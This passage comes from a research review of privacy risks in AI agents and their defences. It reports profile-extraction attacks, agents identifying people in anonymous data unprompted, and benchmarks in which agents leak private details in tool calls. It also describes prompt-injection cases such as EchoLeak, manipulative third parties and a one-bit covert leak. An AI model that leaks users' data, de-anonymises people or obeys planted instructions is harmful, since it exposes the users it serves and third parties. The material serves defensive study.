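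Li and colleagues ran the UMPeek attack on about 49,000 test cases, with up to 16 follow-up requests each. They measured success with an F1 score, which is high only if the attacker's claims are mostly correct and cover most of the profile. UMPeek scored 0.62, and the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.10. The choice of questions mattered more than their number. On a smaller set of cases, UMPeek scored 0.65, while a fixed list of about as many questions scored 0.28.

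The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests, it scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative. The researchers used invented users and tested only 20 facts per service, after confirming that the service remembered each one. The result therefore shows how easily a remembered fact leaks, but not what share of a real user's history an attacker could recover.

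Checking each answer for private information before sending it was a weak defence. After 16 follow-ups, recovery was still about 65% of its undefended level with one such check and about 90% with another, because each answer looked harmless on its own. A stricter method compared every choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and blocked choices that revealed too much. This reduced UMPeek's average score to 0.19, but the agent also did worse at its tasks. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a personal agent has to act on what it knows about its user.

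### Putting a name to an anonymous query

Removing a user's name and IP address works only if nobody can identify her from what is left. If independent clues fit fractions p₁, p₂ and so on of a population of N people, the expected number who fit all of them is

N × p₁ × p₂ × …

In a city of 800,000, three independent clues that each fit one person in a hundred would together fit 0.8 people on average. Real clues often overlap, so more people would usually fit all three, but a few ordinary details can still be enough to identify someone.

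Identifying someone in anonymous data used to take an expert and a lot of work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether language model agents can do it. In one test, they gave the agent two film ratings, with slightly altered scores and dates, and asked it to find the matching person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a well-known specialist method from 2008 and 0.1% for guessing. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method were all right at least 97% of the time.

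The researchers then gave an agent with web access search histories that AOL published in 2006. It identified 10 people from 40 histories, and the researchers confirmed each identity from public evidence. They had picked histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so this 25% success rate is much too high for search users in general. The agent identified only one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations with names and email addresses masked. All of these models are now outdated, and newer ones are probably better at this.

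An agent may identify someone even when nobody asks it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in common. When asked only for a routine analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction cut Claude's rate to 7% and lowered its task score slightly, from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked Claude to find a named target, the same instruction also nearly eliminated identification, but the task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

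Someone who sees several of the clinic user's searches could link them and identify her, even though no single search identifies her. Sending each search through a separate anonymous connection would make the searches harder to link, and trimming them would leave fewer clues in each. Neither measure helps against a model host that reads the prompts, because the host already has the whole conversation.

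### Which signals survive private inference

None of these experiments tested encrypted inference, confidential inference or PIR. The table is deduced from how each protection works, assuming it works as designed and adds no padding.

| Signal | Encrypted inference | Confidential inference | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of model replies | Only the number and timing of tokens remain | Survives | Doesn't apply |
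| Sites the agent visits | Survives, and moves to the user's own connection | Survives | Survives, since PIR hides the record but not the database |
| Speed of cached prompts | Disappears, since the host can't tell that two prompts match | Survives if users share a cache inside the machine | Doesn't apply |
| Choices on a website | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Choices that reflect a hidden profile | Survives | Survives | Survives |
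| Identifying clues in the text | Hidden from the model host, not from tools | Hidden from the model host, not from tools | Hidden from the database's owner |

Encrypted inference protects well against leaks from the model's computation, because ciphertexts can all be the same size and a host that can't read the prompt can't take shortcuts that depend on it. Confidential inference runs the model with its usual shortcuts, so the operator has to add padding and separate the caches. PIR removes only the last kind of clue, and only for lookups in databases that offer it. No form of private inference can hide a choice from the website where the agent makes it.

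### Why real traffic is harder to read

In most of the traffic experiments, every example belonged to a category the classifier was trained to recognise. Pouryousef and colleagues also assume that the observer can tell where each interaction starts and ends. On a home connection, the agent's traffic mixes with video calls, software updates and other people's browsing, and most of the combined traffic fits none of the categories. If the agent runs on its operator's servers, an observer there has to separate the traffic of thousands of customers.

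Classifiers can also lose accuracy when the system they observe changes. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on teams whose agents all talked to one another and tested it on teams with a central coordinator, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Accuracy could also fall when a provider updates its model or starts to batch tokens. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that an observer needs separately trained classifiers for each agent and provider, and still gets only a probable answer. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 existing methods on agent traffic and found that they often confused tasks that produced similar patterns.

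Other differences favour the observer. McDonald and Bar Or found that their classifiers kept improving with more training data. They also tested only single questions, whereas a real observer may watch the same person for months. If false alarms occurred independently in 0.13% of conversations, two given conversations would both trigger one only about once in 600,000 cases. False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though, because a law student who often asks about fraud could set off the same one every week.

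## Agent benchmarks: what agents disclose in tool calls and which defences help

If an agent types a private fact into an email or a search box, the recipient can read it without analysing packet sizes. To measure how often this happens, researchers give agents invented users and ordinary tasks, then check what they send. Encrypting the model calls wouldn't change the results.

### Which disclosures count as wrong

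Most of these tests rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting the information belongs to. *Air Gap* (Bagdasaryan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) lists the factors that matter: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, its type, the activity it serves and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can turn a proper disclosure into a violation. In the clinic example, the doctor may tell a pharmacist that the woman takes lithium, but the pharmacist may not tell her employer.

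A list of secret data types can't capture this. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) gives an example from an OpenAI livestream in December 2024. The presenters asked ChatGPT to organise a Secret Santa, and it drafted a group email that told everyone who was giving what to whom and advised them to keep the gifts a surprise. A filter for medical records and card numbers would have let the email through.

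In Mireshghallah's 2023 benchmark, ConfAIde, GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95% of the time and GPT-4 22%. PrivacyLens (2024) tested tool use instead of conversation, and GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in more than a quarter of cases. AgentDAM (2025) tested whether web agents practise data minimisation while carrying out tasks.

### From a theory to a score

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, turn the theory into two lists. Each scenario specifies the contents of the user's apps, a request and a recipient. It also names the items that the agent must share, V_share, and those that it must not, V_leak. If a is what the agent sends, then

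- the agent completes the task if V_share ⊆ a, and
- it leaks if V_leak ∩ a contains anything.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies. The supplies are on a shopping list that also contains personal items, so an agent that copies the whole list completes the task but reveals the personal items to the colleague.

An agent could get a perfect privacy score by refusing every task. Goel and Gurevych therefore also report leaks as a share of the tasks the agent attempted, L/(1 − R), where L is the leak rate and R the refusal rate. One model leaked in 18.8% of tasks but refused 41.9%, so it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

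*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide what belongs on the second list. The model proposes items from 39 fixed types, then judges each one in three roles: a person who is strict about privacy, a pragmatist and someone who hardly cares. An item stays only if all three object to disclosing it. Further checks compare the item with a privacy law and confirm that the agent can do the task without it. One model in three roles is weaker evidence than three people would be, but human reviewers largely agreed with the results.

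### How often agents disclose too much

Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check among the files and included details from it. The table lists eight of the combinations.

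| Model | Agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
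| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All the agents were good at the tasks, so skill doesn't explain the differences in leakage. The software around the model also affects leakage, since Claude Opus 5 leaked 11 percentage points more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

These rates are much too high to use as estimates for everyday work. The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had already leaked. They also worded the instructions to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a briefing that readers could understand without other documents. A task counts as a leak even if the agent leaks only one item. The average task has about three protected items, so if items leaked independently, a leak rate of about 12% per item would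 produce the 32.5% in the first row.

Claude Opus 5 tended to leak repeatedly on the same tasks. If it had leaked with the same 32.5% probability on every task, five runs would have produced at least one leak on 86% of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵), but the actual figure was 46%. This is mildly encouraging for developers, who can look for the situations that cause leaks. For users, more use still means more leaks. Mireshghallah reports that in a test of models with memory, leakage rose from zero to 20% over 50 queries.

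Agents protect data that looks sensitive better than data that is sensitive only in context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They were also relatively careful with medical conditions. Agents leaked more from the calendar than from any other application. The clinic user's agent might therefore leave "lithium" out of an email to her manager but still say that she is busy on Tuesday because she has an appointment with a psychiatrist.

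Goel and Gurevych found similar differences among 15 slightly older agents. The agents leaked in 67.9% of 117 scenarios on average, ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated search had picked these scenarios because other models leaked in them, so the absolute figures are again too high. Three simple fixes each cut leakage on attempted tasks by 33 to 36 points, and the agents also completed more tasks, so much of the leakage was evidently not needed to help the user.

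Telling an agent to be careful is less reliable. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether five models would copy a user's age, gender, income bracket or occupation into a tool call. With no visible rule, they did so in 66.7% of sessions. A general instruction to minimise data lowered this to 60.0%, a ban on the particular fields to 46.7%, and the strictest rule to 26.7%. Each figure comes from only 30 sessions, so the drop from 66.7% to 60.0% is a difference of two sessions and could be chance, though the drop from 66.7% to 26.7% probably isn't.

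### Leaks through search queries

A research agent can leak private information through its web searches alone. *MosaicLeaks* tests this with tasks made of linked questions, most of which alternate between a company's private documents and the web, so the agent needs private facts to decide what to search for next. Another language model plays the adversary and sees all the web queries in order, as a search company would, but nothing else.

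In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at Lee's Market, a company, then searches for something else with a query that includes the figure 15%. No single query contains the whole secret, but the adversary can work out that traffic grew by 15%. A run counts as a leak if the adversary recovers at least one private fact, even partly.

| Version of the model Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked |
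|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve them and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from its queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The second row shows a risk of training agents for success alone, as developers usually do. That training made the agent search more, which gave the adversary more information to use.

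The privacy training uses a small classifier that estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks something. Each new batch of queries, w, gets a penalty if it leaks by itself or if it makes the recent queries, W, more revealing. The second penalty is

max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

If the earlier queries had a leak probability of 0.3 and the new batch raises it to 0.8, the penalty is 0.3. If the earlier queries were already at 0.7, the penalty is 0.1 because the new batch adds less to the risk.

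The trained model made more web searches than the original, 5.1 per task instead of 3.8, but worded them differently, naming the company in 16.8% of queries instead of 42.9%. A privacy prompt without training lowered leakage only to 25.5%, mostly because the agent searched less.

All of these figures depend on the adversary's skill. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the original adversary on 100 tasks, it found leaks in 14.3% of the trained model's runs, about twice as many as the original found on the same tasks. Leaving out the company's name helps only if the search engine can't identify the company another way, such as from the account sending the queries.

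### Accidents, attacks and the lethal trifecta

Nobody tried to trick the agents in these tests, but an attacker can make disclosure much worse through prompt injection. This attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The clinic user's agent has all three, since it reads her notes, opens a stranger's web page and can send information out in its web searches.

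Willison advises users to avoid the combination and distrusts filters said to catch 95% of attacks. Even if a filter does catch 95%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send out private data without any action by the user. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was in place by June (Willison, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that there is no evidence that criminals used the flaw.

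OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks routes through which ChatGPT could send a user's data to outsiders. OpenAI launched this optional setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). When the setting is on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research.

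OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that, with the setting on, planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, and connected apps may still leak data. The setting doesn't affect memory, the use of chats for training or the network access of the coding agent Codex. It protects against outsiders who plant instructions, but OpenAI still reads the prompts. It would also prevent most of the clinic task, because ChatGPT couldn't sign in to the staff portal or check which psychiatrists have places this week.

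Karthikeyan and colleagues, who built AgentCrypt, argue that the trifecta's untrusted content isn't necessary for a leak. Once an agent can read private data and communicate with outsiders, a random model error is enough. The benchmarks clearly show that such leaks happen. But the trifecta is still useful for judging how bad a leak may be, because an attacker can choose what to steal and where to send it, whereas an accidental leak usually goes to a colleague or a search engine.

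### Letting a local model edit what goes out

One kind of defence puts a small, trusted model on the user's device, between her and a stronger remote model. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), the local model rewrites the user's request without the private details, the remote model answers the rewritten request, and the local model combines that answer with the original request.

The researchers tested PAPILLON on real ChatGPT conversations in which people had revealed names, companies and similar details. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, the final answer was at least as good as the original ChatGPT answer for 85.5% of requests. On average, 7.5% of the private items reached the remote model. A typical request contained three such items, so about one reached it for every four or five requests. The 85.5% figure is fairly rough, because a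 language model judged the quality and human raters agreed with it only 65% to 71% of the time. The local and remote models are also long outdated.

PAPILLON's score counts only identifying details, not the subject of the request. If the clinic user's local model removes her name and employer but sends a question about lithium and ibuprofen, the remote host still learns that somebody takes both.

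The rewriting is harder in medicine because the specialist model may ask follow-up questions. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), a local medical agent consults remote specialist models over several turns and decides what to reveal in each one. It also saves general lessons from their advice to reuse for later patients with similar conditions. With Gemma 4 12B as the local model, PrivMeSA was 6.6 percentage points more accurate than PAPILLON.

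Another approach replaces private values with labels. *PAAC* (2026) starts from the observation that a cloud model can often plan with roles, such as "the payer's account", while the device holds the actual values. This works well for filling in forms, where the plan is the same whatever the account number. It can't work for a question about drug interactions, since the answer depends on the specific drugs.

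All these systems need to beat the simplest alternative, answering every query on the device, which reveals nothing to a remote model. *Need to Know* (2026), which rewrites queries according to contextual integrity, includes on-device answering as a baseline. As local models improve, the benefit of asking a remote one shrinks.

Agents that operate a computer also send the remote model a description of the screen, which may include notifications and other open windows. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a local model to score each element on the screen from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for necessity to the task. It removes elements the task doesn't need, replaces necessary but sensitive values with placeholders, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, when the agent is answering an email, a login code in a notification should score high on sensitivity and low on necessity.

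An error in the necessity score matters most for elements of that kind, so the training multiplies each error by

1 + λ × (s/10) × (1 − n/10)

With λ = 1, a login code with s = 9 and n = 1 gets a weight of 1.81, while an unimportant menu item with s = 1 and n = 1 gets 1.09. Across 662 screen-task pairs, MINIM substantially reduced unnecessary sharing of sensitive material and kept most of what the task needed. These results measure whether the right buttons and text were kept, which is not quite the same as whether an agent could finish the task. MINIM assumes that the remote model follows the rules but may try to learn private information from what it receives, and it leaves prompt injection to other defences.

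### Giving the agent less to begin with

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested agents against a third party that tries to talk them into revealing more. They gave models the profiles of invented users and tasks such as booking a restaurant. An agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have kept private when the third party asked plainly, but 45% when the third party lied about the situation, for example by claiming an emergency.

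Their defence, AirGapAgent, uses two models. The first receives the user's task and full profile, and selects the data that the task requires before any contact with the outsider. The second talks to the outsider but receives only that selection, so it can't reveal the rest of the profile, however persuasive the outsider is. Protection under the same attack rose to 97%, with a small loss of usefulness.

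The remaining 3% presumably comes from poor selections by the first model. The test was also fairly simple, with one question per conversation and profiles written as neat lists. In a longer task, the agent may discover halfway through that it needs other information, and the design then sends the decision back to the user, which is safe but interrupts her. AirGapAgent would suit the clinic user's booking agent, which needs her name and phone number but not her prescription. But it wouldn't hide anything from the company that hosts the first model, because that model reads the whole profile.

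### Tracking private data and blocking it by rule

The defences so far all depend on a model's judgement about what is private. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to data and enforces rules with ordinary software. When a program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both:

label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

The software allows a message only if its recipient has permission to see every label on it. A search query made from "psychiatrist" and "Leeds" would carry the labels "specialist" and "city", and the search company would need permission for both. If a language model reads labelled text, the cautious rule is to apply those labels to everything it then writes, because nobody can tell which words influenced the output. Labels can therefore spread to text that reveals nothing and cause the software to block it.

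*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which treats even the model and its provider as untrusted. The user stores her private data in a database that the model can't read, and her prompts refer to items by name. For example, she asks whether she can vote "given my age" instead of writing that she is 20. The model writes a program that uses these names, and GAAP runs it with the real values. GAAP asks the user's permission before sending data to a new recipient, and remembers her answer. It also logs disclosures, in case a service later returns her data in another task.

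GAAP blocked every attempt to extract data in the tests, including some that succeeded against other systems, and its agents completed about as many tasks as less protected agents. It guarantees only confidentiality, so planted instructions could still make the agent book the wrong doctor, as long as no data went to an unapproved recipient. The guarantee also covers only data that the user keeps out of her prompts, which takes some discipline.

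*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows why privacy rules should be enforced outside the model. The researchers examined an earlier defence, a detailed prompt that tells the agent to check who is asking and obtain consent before it shares anything. With this prompt, 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items leaked under the attacks it was designed for, but 43.8% to 75.6% leaked when the researchers disguised their requests as ordinary work. Leakage rose because the model often didn't recognise the disguised messages as requests for information and never started the checks.

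The paper's own system, FlowSeal, labels each record by its source and checks every attempt to write or share data, regardless of how the model interprets the situation. Across eight attacks, 0% to 3.3% of the items leaked. With FlowSeal, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal needs a language model to recognise reworded protected facts, which may be why some leaks remain, but that model never receives the attacker's conversation. Unlike GAAP, FlowSeal doesn't try to stop prompt injection.

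Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced protection. It is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both secrets pieced together from several steps and inferences across sessions. They add that no benchmark yet tracks an agent across databases, files, memory and tools under a single privacy policy, so nobody has fully tested that advantage.

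### Encryption between agents and encrypted stores

AgentCrypt enforces similar rules with identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key, including a role such as "Aron's manager". A key service gives the matching private key to whoever holds that role. If a result depends on two records, AgentCrypt encrypts it under a combined name, "policy A and policy B". The key service can generate every private key, so users have to trust it completely.

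This gives stronger protection than relying on an agent that scores well on a benchmark. Karthikeyan and colleagues argue that in a regulated industry one failure can break the law, so an agent that behaves well on average isn't good enough. AgentCrypt suits banks and hospitals, which know in advance which roles may see which records.

*Privacy-Preserving LLM Interaction with Socratic Chain-of-Thought Reasoning...* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the reasoning from the data. In its example, a user called Alice asks why she keeps getting a fever.

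1. A powerful remote model receives the general question. It works out how to approach the problem and which facts about Alice would help, without seeing her records.
2. Her device turns these smaller questions into embeddings and uses them to search her records, which stay under homomorphic encryption during the search.
3. A small local model combines the records it finds with the remote model's reasoning and writes the answer.

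The computationally heavy reasoning can therefore run unencrypted on a strong model, and only the search needs homomorphic encryption. The weak point is the general question, which can still reveal private details. "Why do I keep having fever?" reveals little, but the clinic user can't ask about her two drugs without naming them. She could instead ask how to check any two drugs for interactions, but the small local model would then have to apply the advice correctly by itself.

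### The clinic example with GAAP

Suppose the clinic user runs GAAP on her laptop, with an ordinary remote model. She has stored her two medicines, her city, the type of specialist she needs and her portal password. She types: "Check whether my two medicines interact, find a specialist of the type I need near me who accepts new patients, and look up my sick-leave allowance." She lets each tool receive what it needs but doesn't let the model host see any of her data. The table shows the result of applying GAAP's rules by hand to this invented case.

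| Recipient | What it still receives | What the task loses |
|---|---|---|
| Router and model host | Her request in general terms, and the names of the stored items | The model can't explain the database's reply or compare psychiatrists |
| Drug database | The names of both drugs | Nothing |
| Search company | "Psychiatrist", "new patients" and "Leeds" | Results specific to bipolar disorder |
| Psychiatrist's website | A visit to the page | Nothing |
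| Employer's portal | Her login and the visit to the sick-leave policy | Nothing |

The search now reveals less, because the model never received the word "lithium" and so couldn't infer "bipolar disorder" and add it to the query. With the invented figures from earlier, the search company learns 5 bits about her condition instead of 10. GAAP doesn't change what the employer sees, and her agent's choice of links on the psychiatrist's website could still reveal her condition.

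The first row shows the largest loss. The database's reply mentions both drugs, so GAAP doesn't pass it to the model, and she has to interpret the technical text herself. The program also has to choose a psychiatrist by a fixed rule, such as the first page that contains the words "accepting new patients". If she let the model host read the replies, she could get a proper answer, but the host would learn which drugs she takes.

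Private inference would help with this problem. If the host ran the model in attested hardware, she could let the model read the replies without exposing them to the host's staff, and GAAP would still control what the tools receive. She would also have to answer GAAP's questions carefully. This task could easily trigger half a dozen of them the first time, and if she clicks "allow" on all of them, GAAP gives her little more than a record of where her data went.

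## Arguments over what private inference is worth

In June 2026, Apple announced that Siri would use Google's models, running on protected hardware. The next day, Matthew Green argued on his blog that the protection probably works but that users should still be nervous, because it guards against the wrong adversary. A second dispute is about misuse. AI companies want to catch people who use their models for cyberattacks and other crimes, but it is unclear how well they can do that without reading prompts. The disputes are connected because a misuse detector is a program that reads private text and reports on it.

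### Green's business dinner

Green imagines an agent that plans a business dinner for six people. His argument has five premises:

1. A useful agent needs private context. It has to know when the guests are in town and that one of them, Mike, is badly allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. Such facts are scattered across texts, emails and notes, so the agent has to read widely. It may also find out that Mike is having an affair.
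2. Private inference probably does keep all this from the company that runs the model.
3. An agent that can't contact anyone can do little more than summarise messages and draft replies. To arrange the dinner, it has to search for a free table and send invitations.
4. What gets out then depends on the agent's judgement. An efficient way to find a restaurant is to send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful model that isn't private, including facts that have nothing to do with food.
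5. No cryptographic method protects a user from an agent whose designer built it to send her data out.

Green concludes that the host is only a small part of the problem. He is more worried about search operators, outsiders and governments.

The company that runs the search engine may also design the agent. It would then receive queries based on years of private messages that it could never read directly, and could use those queries to target advertising. Green finds it hard to believe that the heads of the big technology companies haven't noticed this. He doesn't name any agent built for this purpose, so this part of his argument is about incentives.

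Outsiders can plant instructions in an email or text to the user, which the agent will read. Green considers such agents an especially bad case of the lethal trifecta.

A government could require agents to look for crimes and report them. Green points to British rules for encrypted messengers, Britain's power to demand technical changes from companies, and Apple's 2021 proposal to check users' photos for child sexual abuse material. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, but a company could decide to search for crimes itself and report the serious ones.

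In early December 2026, Congress was about to vote on a defence bill that might include the STOP CSAM Act. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, warns that the act threatens the privacy of everyone who uses encrypted messaging. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against such laws. An agent that reads messages on a user's phone would give a company a way to search them without breaking encryption.

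The benchmarks support Green's fourth premise, since agents that are good at their tasks still share much more than the tasks need. The fifth is true, but it covers less than it seems to. Green says that the difference between a helpful agent and a government spy is mainly a matter of prompting, perhaps with some extra training. If a company publishes its agent's standing instructions and attestation covers them, outsiders can check for an instruction to report suspicious messages. They can't do the same with training, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what would make it report someone, so this openness could miss an agent that was trained to spy.

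### The objection from encrypted messaging

Green accepts that private inference probably keeps the host out. Some defenders of encrypted messaging don't accept even that.

*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) sets out the EFF's position. End-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that the company behind a messaging app can't read the messages, but it has never controlled what happens after a message arrives on a phone, and AI features make that gap more important. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone, but they question whether TEEs solve the problem when processing moves to a company's server. In its guidance for companies, EFF demands that AI built into a device never get access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, and that users have an accessible way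 to turn it off.

Even consent is hard to get right, because a conversation has more than one participant. Suppose the woman in the clinic example tells her sister about the diagnosis in an encrypted chat, and her sister has opted in to AI summaries. The woman's messages then go to a server without her consent, and she may never find out.

In an article, the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, also calls AI a fundamental risk to the confidentiality of these messages. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post by the same writer, says that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends running any AI on the user's own device.

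The hardware attacks support the post on this point, since a company with its own data centres has the access they require. But how much this matters depends on what the protected service replaces. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes two Meta features built on the same protected hardware. Incognito Chat is a text-only conversation with Meta's AI, and people who switch to it from an ordinary chatbot gain privacy. Side Chat lets people use the AI within their existing WhatsApp conversations. It gives a server access to messages that no server could read before, so those conversations become less private even when the hardware is well protected.

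*Meta AI's Incognito Chat* makes the best case for the first kind of feature. Someone who doesn't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask, and she loses the benefit of an answer. A company's promise not to look may not reassure her, so she needs a technical guarantee.

Running the AI locally answers the EFF's objection but not Green's. A local agent keeps the messages away from the host, but it still sends out searches and invitations, and a stranger's email can mislead it.

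Withholding data from the agent is one defence that works against all of Green's adversaries. Klosowski (2026) reports in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that Signal has updated its phone apps to make it harder for agents to read private chats, and that this barrier is on by default. But if Mike mentioned his allergy only on Signal, the agent may book a Sichuan restaurant.

### Three replies to Green

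The most direct reply is that hosts are a proven danger. Break-ins and resellers exposed prompts throughout 2026, and *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Conversations* (Cox, 2026) discusses the contractors who read real users' prompts. Green is right that the host is only one of several adversaries, but it gets the most data, as in the clinic example, so blocking its access is worthwhile even if others still see something. The reply is weaker when the search operator also designed the agent, because it could make the queries as detailed as it likes.

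Another reply is to deny the agent open internet access. A reader who commented on Green's post says this is Apple's design. In the reader's account, software on the phone decides when to use a cloud model, general knowledge comes from an index that Apple compiled in advance, and the agents can't reach the public internet. The reader had lost the links to their sources and wasn't sure how such an agent could book a table. Apple confirms in its description of the expanded Private Cloud Compute that the servers run agents that use tools. This is consistent with the comment, since a tool can be an app on the phone, but it doesn't establish that the agents have no internet access.

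If the comment is accurate, the design removes several of the outsiders that Green worries about. A search company gets no queries, and a web page can't plant instructions during a task, although a malicious email still could. But Apple would be both the designer and the owner of the index, the combination Green fears most, unless the index lookups are private too. Apple already uses private information retrieval for some lookups. Like other stored collections, the index would also be little help with information that changes from week to week.

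The third reply is to let agents share data but limit the output. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference...* (Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party for problems too large or complex for cryptography. Several parties give the model their private data. It keeps nothing afterwards, and its environment allows only the kind of output they agreed on.

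For Green's dinner, the guests' agents could all submit their calendars, and the agreed output could be one of 32 evenings. The result reveals at most 5 bits (log₂ 32), however much the calendars contain. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry could make the model choose a bad evening, but couldn't make it print everyone's appointments.

This is an improvement on putting thirty facts in a search box, but limiting the number of bits doesn't limit the harm they can do. A hidden instruction could make the model reveal in one bit whether Mike is having an affair, by choosing an evening in the first half of the month if he is and in the second half if he isn't. Users would also have to trust the model's competence and the environment around it, whereas cryptography would give them a proof. Restaurants would need to submit their free tables to the same system, so it shares private retrieval's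 adoption problem.

### Watching users or watching models

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, argues against reading users' prompts for safety. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports remarks he made in October to the economist Tyler Cowen. Marlinspike says that labs now score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers, and that no earlier surveillance system has been as large or efficient. He would instead have labs monitor their general models, using narrow models that are each trained to recognise one kind of bad behaviour. Marlinspike has a commercial interest in this view because he runs Confer, a chat service whose conversations he says only the user can read.

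AI companies reply that some misuse can be detected only by looking across conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives an example. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a defender, but together they look more like a planned attack.

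Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers sometimes use credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is difficult to detect without watching traffic for unusual behaviour. Anthropic gives these reasons for its requirement to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

The stolen credentials example is a problem for Marlinspike's proposal because a model with good tendencies can still help a thief who looks like a legitimate customer and splits the work into harmless pieces. The proposal works better against an agent that misbehaves on its own. How much misuse each approach would miss is an empirical question, but the companies hold most of the relevant records, and outsiders can't check them.

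### Leaving the text with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep their safety checks while giving up stored prompts. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. Its earlier checks for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers looked at each interaction separately. Automated systems analyse the text, which stays in storage that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer has. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act. Customers can choose to share the text if they want to appeal.

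Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for activity such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic sends the flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so the protection depends on which ones a customer turns on.

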